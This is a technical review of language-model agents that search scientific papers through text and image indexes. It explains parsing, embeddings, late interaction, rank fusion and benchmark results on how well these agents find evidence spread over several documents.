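# Language-model agents that search scientific papers through text and image indexes: how well they find evidence spread over several documents

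## What the task is and the terms it uses

A literature-search agent is a language model with search tools over a collection of scientific papers. A user asks a question in plain language. The model searches the collection, opens some of the results, and writes an answer. The evidence for that answer may be in a paragraph, a table or a figure, and often in more than one paper.

To test such a system, researchers choose a fixed collection of papers and write questions, each with a *reference answer* that they treat as correct and complete. Many also mark the *gold evidence*, meaning the passages, pages or figures needed to answer the question. The system gets the question and the tools, and a grader (a person or another language model) compares the system's answer with the reference answer.

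*VecTree-RAG* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, introduced MOSAIC, a small benchmark of 49 questions over 124 papers in materials and computational science. Each question needs evidence from five to seven of those papers. Twenty-four questions require a conclusion that no single paper states, 13 require facts from across the papers, and 12 require a comparison. The gold evidence is a list of document-and-page pairs. The agent has seven tools, including one that searches for papers, one that returns the text of chosen pages and one that returns a figure as an image. A language model drafted the questions and reference answers, and only automatic checks screened them, so an answer that doesn't match the reference is not always the agent's mistake.

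Collections in practical use are larger. *Accelerating experimental spintronics research through context provisioning for LLM agents* (Kumar, Leutner and Kläui, 2026) describes a system at the University of Mainz that gives agents access to about 10,000 physics documents, with a pool of 63,825 figures.

### The vocabulary of search

Before anyone can search the papers, software cuts their text into *passages*, short stretches often known as chunks. In the Mainz system a passage has at most 510 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A second model turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in Mainz) that places texts with similar meanings close together. A *vector store* is a database of embeddings. At search time the same model embeds the query, and the store returns the items that lie closest to it, usually by cosine similarity:

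$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Searching this way is called dense search.

*Lexical search* matches words instead. The usual scoring formula is BM25, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write as

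$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here *f* is the number of times the word *t* occurs in document *d*, |*d*| is the document's length, avgdl is the average document length in the collection, and *k*₁ and *b* are constants. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and a longer document scores lower for the same number of occurrences. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the word, so rare words count for more. In the Mainz collection, "skyrmion", a kind of magnetic whirl, occurs in 2,764 of 9,965 documents, so its IDF is about 1.3 using natural logarithms. A word in only ten of those documents would have an IDF of 6.9. The field's own vocabulary therefore does little to distinguish papers in a specialist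 collection.

Lexical search is good at matching exact strings, such as a sample name, while dense search is good at matching paraphrases. Many systems run both and merge the rankings.

A plotted curve contains no words to match, so agents use a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input, to work with figures. Some of these models embed images and text queries in the same space, so that a typed question can retrieve a plot. Others answer questions about a figure that the agent has already opened. A common design keeps the prose in one vector store and the figures or page images in another.

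An *agent* is a language model that chooses an action, such as a search, receives the result, and repeats until it answers. The model making those choices is the *planner*. The ordinary code around it, which van Duijn and colleagues call the *harness*, builds the prompts, runs the tools and stores the results. In *static retrieval*, one query produces one ranked list, with no further searches.

### Measuring a search

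Suppose a question has four gold pages, and a search returns ten pages with gold ones at positions 2, 5 and 9.

- *Recall@k* is the share of all gold items that appear in the first *k* results. Recall@5 is 2/4, or 0.5, and recall@10 is 3/4, or 0.75.
- *Precision@k* is the share of the first *k* results that are gold. Precision@5 is 2/5, or 0.4, and precision@10 is 3/10, or 0.3.
- *Mean reciprocal rank* takes 1 divided by the position of the first gold item and averages it over questions. This question contributes 1/2. If two others have their first gold page at positions 1 and 4, the mean is (1/2 + 1 + 1/4)/3, or about 0.58.

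Mean reciprocal rank counts only the first gold page retrieved, so it suits questions with a single source but is a poor guide when the evidence is spread across five papers.

The meaning of recall also depends on how the test is designed. Kumar and colleagues had a language model generate each question from one passage or figure, and only that item counts as correct, even if another passage answers the question equally well. Their recall@10 is the share of questions for which that item appears in the first ten results.

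An agent runs many searches, so evaluators usually score everything it gathered as one set. If it opens 12 different pages, and 3 of them are among the question's 5 gold pages, its *evidence recall* is 0.6 (3/5) and its *evidence precision* is 0.25 (3/12). Neither measure is much use alone. On MOSAIC, Zhong and colleagues tried a static system that passed 232 passages to the model for every question. Its recall was 0.661 and its precision 0.019, while their agent's recall was 0.586 and its precision 0.221. Although the agent had lower recall, its answers had higher *coverage*, the share of facts in the reference answers that an answer contains, at 53% against 29% for the static system.

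### Why one search is often not enough

In an invented example, an agent must find how many charging cycles a certain sodium cell with a tin anode lasts before it reaches the end of its life. Paper A plots the cell's capacity against the number of cycles. Its text never gives the answer, but its methods section cites Paper B for the end-of-life criterion. Paper B, a guide to testing lithium cells, defines end of life as the cycle at which capacity falls below 80% of its value at the third cycle. In the plot, capacity at the third cycle is 120 units, so the threshold is 96 units, and the curve crosses it near cycle 410.

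A single search with the question as written has a fair chance of returning Paper A but little chance of returning Paper B, which mentions neither sodium nor tin, because dozens of other papers on sodium cells are closer to the query. The agent can write a good second query only after it has opened Paper A and seen the citation. If it doesn't follow the citation and assumes 80% of the *first* cycle's capacity (say 130 units, for a threshold of 104), it will read off a crossing near cycle 290 and give a plausible but wrong answer that cites the right plot.

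Measured gains from repeated searching are modest. On *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for finding academic papers, static dense search had a recall@100 of 0.206, and combined dense and lexical search had 0.212. Agents that searched over several rounds reached between 0.269 and 0.312. The best agent found about 50% more of the relevant papers than either of the other methods, but still missed more than two-thirds of them.

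*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tests whether agents can retrieve the papers that inspired a piece of research, and they did no better than plain retrieval. About two-thirds of the gold papers an agent saw came from its first search, which used the query as given, and later searches added few. About half of the gold papers did not appear in any search. The difference is probably due partly to the task. Paper A names the next thing to look for, whereas a request for papers that inspired a study gives the agent far fewer clues.

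### From one retrieval to a loop

The idea of joining a language model to a searchable index got its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation, from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, embedded each one, and trained a text generator together with the model that embeds the queries. For a question *x*, the system retrieves the top few passages *z* and weighs the answers *y* that each would support:

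$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The index gave the model a memory that its developers could inspect and replace without retraining it. In 2020, the system gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a standard set, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model with no index. When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the system still got 11.8% right from what it had learned in training, an early sign that a right answer does not prove the search succeeded. The system searched once per question and did not use the results to search again.

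In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) put search inside a loop in which the model alternated between a written thought, an action and an observation. The model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. *ITER* (2026) groups ReAct with WebGPT and IRCoT as the systems that made search a step in solving the problem, one the model could repeat after examining the evidence.

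On HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% of answers exactly right. The same model got 25.7% when it searched without writing out its thoughts, and 29.4% when it reasoned step by step without searching. In a sample of wrong answers that researchers checked by hand, the model had invented facts in 56% of the failures without search and in none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same step.

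There is also a dispute about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance on tasks such as the text game AlfWorld to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problem, and gives no credit to the alternation of thought and action. The objection bears on the explanation more than on the loop itself, which remains in use. In the 2026 version that Zhong and colleagues write out, the agent's state *s* is the message history, the model picks an action *a* given that state, a tool returns an observation *o*, and the harness appends both:

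$$a_\ell\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_\ell),\qquad s_{\ell+1}=s_\ell\oplus(a_\ell,o_\ell)$$

The loop stops when the action is a final answer, or after 30 rounds.

PaperQA, from 2023, brought this approach to scientific papers with three tools: search for papers, gather evidence from them, and generate an answer. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe its successor, PaperQA2, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. Both systems searched text only. In PaperQA2, the agent writes keywords, and the search tool fetches the matching papers and splits them into passages. The evidence tool ranks the passages by embedding similarity, and a language model then summarizes what each of the top 30 says about the question and scores its relevance. PaperQA2 also adds a fourth tool, which finds papers that cite, or are cited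 by, any paper with a high-scoring summary.

FutureHouse tested it on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper and not in its abstract. In 2024 PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all questions correctly, against 36.7% for the original PaperQA. Nine human experts with up to a week and full internet access scored 67.7%, a difference within the noise. Of the questions it chose to answer, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the humans 73.8%. (Skarlinski and colleagues call this second figure precision, which has nothing to do with precision@k.)

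A version of the agent with a fixed order of steps was significantly less accurate, which the developers attribute to the agent's freedom to change its keywords when the order isn't fixed. In an example from *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), a narrow query about one amino acid in the protein mSandy2 found a single paper, and a broader query then found two more. However, the agent averaged 1.26 searches per question, so it searched only once on most questions.

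Each LitQA2 question is written to have a single source. By July 2026, Zhong and colleagues had reported that their agent scored 92.5% on 54 of these questions, while a static search returning ten passages scored 87.0% on the same set. Their collection held only 61 papers, whereas PaperQA2 had to search the open literature, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. They do suggest that finding one fact in one paper is close to solved for small collections. Assembling an answer from several papers is much harder, as the same agent's 53% coverage on MOSAIC shows.

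### Where evidence drops out

A piece of gold evidence can go missing at five points on its way into the answer.

1. It was never indexed usefully. The software fails to read the file or scrambles a table, or the index holds a figure's caption and nothing about its curve. When Skarlinski and colleagues drew 100 biology papers at random for a separate test, 7 failed at this step.
2. No search returned it. The item is in the index but ranks below the cut-off for every query the agent writes.
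3. The agent never opened it. The item appears in a list of results, and the agent moves on to something else.
4. The agent misread it, taking the wrong value from a plot or overlooking the sentence that mattered.
5. The answer left it out, although the agent had found it and read it correctly.

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier list of failures, drawn from three static systems. It includes documents that rank too low, documents that the system retrieves but drops before the model sees them, answers that the model fails to extract from noisy or contradictory text, and answers that omit available information. Those systems ran a fixed sequence of steps, so they could not fail the way an agent does when it sees a promising title and passes over it.

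In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested agents on 540 questions, each asking the agent to identify one target paper, and logged every search and every attempt to look inside a paper. They compared an agent told to use the full question as its query with one told to write short keyword queries.

| Outcome | Full question as query | Keyword queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96 | 133 |
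| Wrong, target never listed or opened | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong, target listed but never opened | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, agent tried to read the target | 44 | 66 |

Keyword queries cut the number of unseen targets by 269 but produced only 37 more correct answers. Most of the gain in search was lost at the next step, when the agent had the target in a list of results but did not look inside it. The target's position in the list explains only part of this, because the agent never tried to read 83 of the 175 targets that first appeared among the top five results. Poor judgment was not always the cause either, since 167 of the 277 runs in that row ended at a limit on length or turns. Li and Zhao also added the target papers to the full-text part of their index, which makes targets easier to find than they would be in a real search.

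Small losses add up quickly when an answer needs several sources. If 90% of the evidence gets through each of the five points, any one piece reaches the answer 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If a question needs five pieces and the losses are independent, all five reach the answer about 7% of the time.

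## How papers become text and image vector stores

Before an agent can find the capacity plot in Paper A, the hypothetical paper on sodium cells, software has to parse the PDF, split the text into passages, match the plot with its caption, embed the results and store them.

### From PDF to passages

A PDF records which characters go where on a page. It often has no markers for the end of a paragraph, the cells of a table or the caption of a figure, so parsing software has to infer them. *ColPali* (2024), a paper on searching page images, describes the standard steps. A parser extracts the words from the file or, if the page is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) reads them from the image. A layout model then finds the paragraphs, headings, tables and figures. The software then groups the text into passages, and some systems add a written description of each figure.

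The system at Mainz runs two parsers, Docling and GROBID. It stores each paper as a tree of typed blocks, with each block's position on the page and the paper's citation links. An agent can therefore follow a citation directly from one paper to another if both are in the collection. *IRPAPERS* (Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to transcribe images of 3,230 pages from 166 papers. Each page took about 25 seconds and cost $0.017, for a total of $54. Authors' LaTeX files make much of this work unnecessary. *FOTO* (Tohfa and Villaescusa-Navarro, 2026) describes a figure search tool for astronomy built on captions from LaTeX source, which preserves the mathematical symbols.

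Passage length is a compromise, because a long passage mixes several topics in one embedding, while a short one may lack the words that identify its subject. For example, a sentence about "the cell" is hard to match if only the previous paragraph names the cell. *MuaLLM* (Abbineni, Aldowaish and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for circuit-design papers that splits text by paragraph and lets neighbouring passages overlap. This gave better search results than splitting by character count. Other systems index a paper by its hierarchy of sections.

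Matching figures with captions is error-prone. Zafeiriou, Koulouris and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Structure-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Under Data Scarcity, Privacy Constraints and Out-of-Domain Content*, tested it on 969 pictures from reference atlases in forensic pathology, dentistry and geology. Docling gave 44% of the pictures the right caption, and MinerU, another widely used parser, 57%. Most of their failures were pictures left without a caption. Choosing the nearest caption gave the right caption for 73%.

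The best method scored 90%. It replaced the page's content with a red box for the picture, blue boxes for other pictures and numbered green boxes for possible captions, then asked a vision-language model which green box belonged to the red one. The same model scored 84% when given the actual page. Parsers probably do better on ordinary journal articles, because atlas pages have unusually irregular layouts and the test used only pages where more than one pairing was possible.

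### What parsing errors do downstream

In the atlas collections, the caption index included only pictures with captions, so no query could find the rest. The first search result showed what the user had asked for in 45% of dental queries with Docling's pairings and in 96% with the box drawings.

Errors in the text itself are harder to notice. *ParseBench-2* (2026) grades parsing errors by severity, and its critical class includes flipped negations, changed digits and output that stops too early. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) documents a pressure value wrong by six orders of magnitude and a laboratory sheet that lost the list of apparatus in its sidebar. Without the sidebar text, no search can match the apparatus. A wrong number hardly changes a passage's embedding, so the agent still finds the passage and may report the wrong value with a correct citation.

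Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, ran ten parsers on 570 industrial documents and passed the output to the same search-and-answer system. Recognizing characters accurately did not guarantee correct answers. On documents where formatting carries meaning, parsing accuracy averaged 82.9% but answer accuracy only 52.8%. In one contract, the parser dropped the strikethrough from a cancelled deadline, which left both the old and the new number of days in the text. On watermarked documents, answer accuracy (90.2%) was higher than parsing accuracy (80.5%) because the model could often infer damaged words from their surroundings.

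The best parser still did much worse than a perfect transcription on complex layouts. On multi-column pages, the share of evidence retrieved fell by 20 points and answer accuracy by 32. For tables that run across pages, the drops were 11 and 22 points. Accuracy fell further than retrieval, so some of the loss in accuracy arose after the search had succeeded.

Finding the right paper depends much less on clean parsing than getting a value from one of its tables does. In *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval*, Khalighinejad, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2026) searched 8,210 arXiv papers, first using text from the LaTeX source and then using text that two parsers had extracted from the PDFs. They measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right paper is nearer the top of the first ten results. Using parsed text instead of the LaTeX text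 lowered the average score by at most 0.02. These PDFs mostly contain digital text, not scans, and one intact passage is enough to find a paper. An agent that needs a value from a particular table needs that table to be parsed correctly.

### Storing and searching the vectors

The choice of embedding model affects how often a search finds the right passage. In a test by Kumar and colleagues on 230 documents, the right passage was among the first ten results for 93% of questions with BGE-M3, a general-purpose model, and for 75% with SPECTER2, a model trained on citation links between papers.

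Many systems scale every embedding, or vector, to length 1. The denominator of the cosine formula is then 1, and the similarity is just the dot product:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\sum_i q_i\,d_i$$

In a small store, a search can compare the query with every vector. FOTO does this for 482,750 caption vectors of 768 numbers each, which take up about 1.5 GB at four bytes per number. Larger stores usually use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which checks only a fraction of the vectors.

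A common vector index is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which Yury Malkov and Dmitry Yashunin introduced in 2016. It links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A few vectors also appear in sparser upper layers, where the links span longer distances. A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to whichever neighbour is closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current vector, it drops down a layer. In the bottom layer, which holds every vector, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far. A longer list, set by the parameter *ef*, slows the search but makes it less likely to miss a close match.

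### Four ways to make a figure searchable

There are four common ways to represent a figure so that a typed question can match it.

| What the system embeds | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The caption | The authors' terms for materials, methods and conditions | Whatever the authors left out, often the plotted values; figures with no caption |
| A description by a vision-language model | The type of plot, its labels and its visible trends, in words | Details the model misses or gets wrong; specialist terms it doesn't know |
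| The cropped image | Shapes, colours and arrangement, with no caption needed | The caption and surrounding text; fine print, if the model shrinks the image |
| The whole page as an image | The figure beside its caption and nearby text | The figure's exact location; explanations on other pages |

Captions take little compute to embed, but many are too generic to identify a figure on their own. "Capacity retention over 450 cycles" could describe a plot in hundreds of battery papers. Tohfa and Villaescusa-Navarro put the paper's title in front of each caption, and in a pilot with 20,122 figures this raised recall@20 from 0.49 to 0.91. Having a language model rewrite the captions added almost nothing. The size of the gain is uncertain because the model that wrote the test queries had seen the titles. In a later set of queries, only 6.3% contained a rare word that was in the title but not the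 caption, so copying words from titles probably explains only a small part of the gain.

**Descriptions** can include details the caption omits. For Paper A, a good description might mention that capacity falls steadily and drops below 100 units near the end. MuaLLM's developers first used CLIP, a general-purpose embedding model for images and text, but it handled the details of circuit diagrams poorly, so they switched to descriptions that name the type of image, its labelled components and the circuit's function. A language model may invent some of these details. Abbineni and colleagues argue that this doesn't harm the answers, because the descriptions are used only for search and the answering model gets the original image. The original image helps the model read a figure correctly once the agent has found it, but a wrong description can still keep the figure out of the search results.

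**Cropped images** can be indexed without a caption or description, so they are useful for figures that have neither. But they leave out the conditions of an experiment when those are given only in the caption, as they often are. In the Mainz collection, recall@10 was at most 0.05 for cropped images and 0.92 for captions.

Indexing whole pages as images avoids most parsing problems, since the system never has to separate a figure from its caption. But the search returns a whole page, so the agent must find and read the right panel. A page also contains far more detail than one vector can hold, so many systems store hundreds of vectors per page.

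### Many vectors per page

ColPali divides a page image into 1,024 patches and stores a vector for each. It also stores a vector for each word or word piece in the query. To score a page, it finds the best-matching page vector for each query vector and adds up the results. This is late interaction, a method that began in text search:

$$\mathrm{LI}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{N_q}\max_{1\le j\le N_d}\langle q_i,d_j\rangle$$

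Here *q*ᵢ is one of the query's *N*_q vectors and *d*ⱼ is one of the page's *N*_d vectors.

Suppose the query is "tin capacity" and a page has three patches. Their similarities to "tin" are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and to "capacity" 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. Late interaction adds the highest similarity for each word, so the page scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. On another page, every patch has a similarity of 0.5 to both words, for a score of 1.0. If the system averaged each page's patches into one vector, the first page would score only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the second would rank higher. Late interaction preserves small, specific matches such as an axis label.

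The price is storage. Shorten and colleagues used a smaller model of the same type, ColModernVBERT, which produces about 1,000 vectors of 128 numbers per page. Their text index has one vector of 1,024 numbers per page. With four bytes per number, the sizes are:

| Stored for each page | Numbers | Size per page | Size for 3,230 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text vector | 1,024 | 4 KB | 13 MB |
| About 1,000 image vectors | 128,000 | 512 KB | 1.65 GB |
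| One compressed encoding (MUVERA) | 2,560 | 10 KB | 33 MB |

The papers average about 19 pages. At that length, an index of 10,000 papers would need 0.8 GB with one vector per page and about 100 GB with 1,000 vectors per page. The gap is also large in measured indexes. For the 144,653 pages in the collection that Khalighinejad and colleagues built, page images took 1.3 GB with a single-vector model and 47.5 GB with a late-interaction model, which stores many vectors per page.

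ColPali shrinks its index by storing each number in two bytes, which brings a page down to 257.5 KB. Merging similar patches, such as areas of blank background, removed two-thirds of the vectors and kept 97.8% of the search performance on average. Performance fell more on the dataset with the densest text, so merging may also work less well for scientific papers, whose pages have little blank space.

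*MUVERA* (Dhulipala, Hadian and colleagues, 2024) replaces a page's vectors with a single long vector whose dot product with the encoded query approximates the late-interaction score.

1. Random planes divide the embedding space into buckets, so that similar vectors tend to land in the same bucket. Four planes make 16 buckets.
2. In each bucket, the system averages the page's vectors and adds up the query's vectors. If a bucket has no page vector, it takes the nearest one from elsewhere.
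3. A random projection shortens each bucket's vector, in this case to 16 numbers.
4. The system repeats the process with new planes and joins the results. Ten repetitions give 16 × 16 × 10 = 2,560 numbers.

An ordinary HNSW index can then search these encodings. The system takes the best *ef* candidates, fetches their original vectors and ranks them again with the exact formula. Compression costs recall because a page that misses the candidate list never gets an exact score. Shorten and colleagues measured the loss:

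| Search | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact late interaction | 43% | 78% | 93% |
| MUVERA, 1,024 candidates | 41% | 75% | 88% |
| MUVERA, 512 candidates | 37% | 68% | 78% |
| MUVERA, 256 candidates | 35% | 61% | 66% |

The 50-fold saving applies only to the index that the system searches. The original vectors still take up 1.65 GB on disk because the final ranking needs them. The 1,024 candidates are almost a third of this collection, but they would be about 0.5% of a collection of 195,000 pages, where the loss could be larger.

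Dhulipala and colleagues had better results on text collections. MUVERA's recall was on average 10% higher than that of PLAID, an earlier late-interaction search engine, and its latency was 90% lower. They used encodings of up to 10,240 numbers, four times as long, and compressed each to 1,280 bytes by replacing short segments with codes for similar stored segments. Shorter encodings probably explain part of the difference. With about 1,000 vectors per page and 16 buckets, each bucket averages together about 60 patches, which blurs the small matches late interaction is meant to preserve.

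### One shared space or separate stores

A system can embed text and figures in the same vector space with a model such as CLIP. A single query then searches both, and can find a figure without a caption or description. But for a text query, such models often score text higher than images, even when an image is more relevant, so figures can rank too low in the combined results.

MuaLLM turns figures into text before embedding them, so its single store contains only text embeddings. Each figure's entry links to the original image. Khalighinejad and colleagues instead tried using one vector to represent a passage together with one or two nearby figures.

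With separate stores, each kind of item can have the model that suits it best. An agent may choose which store to search, or the system may search both and merge the results. It can't merge them by raw score, because a cosine of 0.6 and a late-interaction score of 14 are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Gordon Cormack, Charles Clarke and Stefan Buettcher proposed in 2009, uses only the positions:

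$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{k+\mathrm{rank}_r(d)},\qquad k=60$$

The sum runs over the ranked lists *r* that contain the item. With *k* = 60, an item ranked 1st on one list and 10th on another scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, while an item ranked 3rd on both scores 2/63 = 0.0317. A larger *k* favors items ranked fairly high on both lists over items ranked first on only one. With *k* = 1, the first item would score higher, at 0.59 to 0.50.

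Fusing the text and image rankings works only if both lists can contain the same items. If one store holds passages and the other holds figures, no item can rank higher by appearing on both lists. The fused list then alternates between passages and figures, with the top passage and top figure tied. Shorten and colleagues avoid this problem because their text and image indexes cover the same pages.

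Fusion also gives a poor list as much weight as a good one. Over 9,642 documents in Mainz, dense search alone had a passage recall@10 of 0.77, and fusing it with lexical search lowered this to 0.63. The lexical search had a recall of only 0.11, partly because it did not give rare words extra weight. An alternative is to rescale each list's scores from 0 to 1 and add them with chosen weights, so that a better method counts for more. Someone has to tune those weights.

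### How published systems combine these choices

MuaLLM searches its single store by embedding and by BM25, combines the weighted scores, and passes the results to a reranker, a model that reorders them by relevance to the query. Preparing a paper costs $0.21. If the agent needs a paper that is not in the store, it can download and index it. In a test with 250 questions on one family of circuits, Abbineni and colleagues report 90.1% recall for the system's answers. The test covers the whole system and does not compare descriptions with CLIP, so we can't tell from it how much the descriptions contributed.

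*Multimodal Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Document Understanding using Open-Source SLMs* (Saucă and Rusnac, 2026) describes a system that runs on one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory and stores everything in PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database. The system drops passages shorter than 60 characters. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model, describes each figure and table, and a text model embeds these descriptions along with the passages. An HNSW index handles dense search, and an inverted index, which lists the entries containing each word, handles lexical search. The system takes 75 results from each, fuses them with *k* = 25, reranks them, and keeps the top three.

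In Bucharest, fusion raised Recall@5 from 0.192 with dense search alone to 0.500, and to 0.538 when the system took 75 candidates from each list instead of 15. Fusion probably helped more than in Mainz because dense search was weak in Bucharest and strong in Mainz. The test was also very small. All the reported shares are multiples of 1/26, which suggests 26 questions. If so, the increase from 15 to 75 candidates gained only one question.

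The small model's descriptions were weaker than those of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a commercial model. On a scale from 1 to 3, a language-model judge gave the small model an average of 1.98 and Gemini 2.47. The parser also sometimes lost the connection between a figure and its surrounding text, so some descriptions lacked the context needed to interpret the figure.

The Mainz system, by Kumar and colleagues, takes the simplest approach to figures, embedding only each figure's label and caption, with no description or image vector. Its agents use dense search with filters such as publication data. When a question is about something visible only in the plot, such as where Paper A's curve crosses 96 units, the agents have to find the figure through its caption's wording or the surrounding text.

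## Text search against image search: which finds the evidence

The Mainz agents search captions because image search rarely found the right figure in a direct comparison. Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on 100 generated questions, each about one of the 63,825 figures. A second model filtered the questions, and the researchers checked that each was specific and did not repeat its source word for word. Searching caption embeddings ranked the right figure first for 85 questions and in the top ten for 92. Searching image embeddings from three general-purpose models (SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and OpenCLIP) ranked it in the top ten for only four or five.

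Captions did better than images even when Kumar and colleagues embedded the captions with the text encoder of each of the three image models instead of BGE-M3. They ran this test because BGE-M3 might simply be a better text model than those encoders.

Other researchers have had quite different results. In some tests text and images are level, and in one, images are clearly ahead.

### Finding a page: IRPAPERS

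Shorten and colleagues compared text search with image search on 3,230 pages from papers about information retrieval. They had a language model write 180 questions, each from a single page, and a search succeeded only if it found that page. The papers share methods and vocabulary, so many wrong pages look relevant.

| Search | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (dense and lexical) | 46% | 78% | 91% |
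| Page images (ColModernVBERT) | 43% | 78% | 93% |
| Both, fused | 49% | 81% | 95% |
| Page images (ColQwen2, a larger model) | 49% | 81% | 94% |
| Text (Voyage 3 Large, commercial) | 52% | 86% | 95% |
| Page images (Cohere Embed v4, commercial) | 58% | 87% | 97% |
| Both commercial models, fused | 58% | 91% | 98% |

Text search is 3 points ahead at the top rank in the first pair, and page-image search is 6 points ahead in the commercial pair, but both leads could be due to chance. In the first pair, only text search put the right page first on 22 questions, and only image search did on 18. If the two searches were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 64% of the time. The commercial pair split 25 to 15 in favor of images, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Each pair also compares two different models, so a lead may reflect the quality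 of the model more than the use of text or images.

Text search and image search often fail on different questions. From the counts above, at least one search in the first pair ranked the right page first on about 100 of the 180 questions (56%), while fusion did so on 49%. An agent that always picked the better index for each question would therefore gain up to 7 points over fusion. With the commercial models, such an agent could reach at most about 66%, compared with 58% for fusion.

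Shorten and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 pages as either text or images, and a language-model judge compared its answers with the reference answers. Without any pages, GPT-4.1 got 16% right.

| Pages given to GPT-4.1 | Correct with text | Correct with images |
|---|---|---|
| The highest-ranked wrong page | 39% | 12% |
| The top result | 62% | 40% |
| The gold page | 74% | 68% |
| The top five results | 82% | 71% |

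When the model was given the gold page, it scored 6 points higher with text than with an image. When it was given the top search result, the gap was 22 points, although the two searches put the right page first about equally often. Most of the extra gap comes from near misses, where the wrong page was far more useful as text than as an image. Shorten and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 as the answering model, so this may be a weakness of that model and not of page images in general. The model also did better with five results than with the gold page alone. Other pages evidently hold useful evidence too, so a search that misses the gold page may still find some.

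The researchers also looked for figures that text can't replace. They found 63 charts, diagrams and other visuals in the 19 papers behind the questions, and asked a language model to write questions about them that a transcript could not answer. The model wrote 30 questions and produced none for the remaining visuals. Even on those 30, GPT-4.1 did better with the transcript of the right page (67%) than with its image (53%), because authors usually explain their figures in words.

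The exception was a t-SNE plot, which arranges data points on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. A transcript gives the plot's labels but not the positions of the clusters. On ten questions about this plot, GPT-4.1 got seven right from the image and three from the text. Shorten and colleagues suggest that images may also work better than text for vector fields and other geometric drawings, but one plot is weak evidence. GPT-4.1 already had the right page in both tests, so they measure only how well it reads a page and not how well it searches for one.

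### Finding a paper: arXivDoc and MAPLE

Khalighinejad and colleagues built the arXivDoc benchmark from 8,210 papers, and the target of each search is a whole paper. A language model wrote each question from a passage of text (229 questions), a table (218) or a figure (100). Later steps removed phrases such as "this figure" from the questions and dropped any question for which lexical search ranked the right paper in its top five results. A paper's score is the score of its best-matching passage, figure or page.

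With only one right paper, at position *r* in the results, the measure they use is simple:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\log_2(1+r)} & r\le 10\\[4pt] 0 & r>10\end{cases}$$

First place scores 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5.

| Index | Model | Text questions | Table questions | Figure questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Qwen3-Embedding | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Text and generated figure descriptions | Qwen3-Embedding | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
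| Passages interleaved with figures | Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Page images | Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Figures only | Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Figures only | OpenCLIP | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

With the same model, interleaved passages and figures scored 0.72 and page images scored 0.69, even though the model had no training on interleaved input. The gain came entirely from text and table questions, and page images scored slightly higher on figure questions.

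Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude that searching page images is consistently weaker than searching text. Their results support this for questions about text, but less clearly for questions about figures. On figure questions, ColQwen2 scored 0.84 with page images, while Qwen3-Embedding scored 0.76 with text. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.78 to 0.90 and 0.68 to 0.83), so either could be better. A newer version, ColQwen2.5, did about as well overall with page images (0.71) as with text (0.70).

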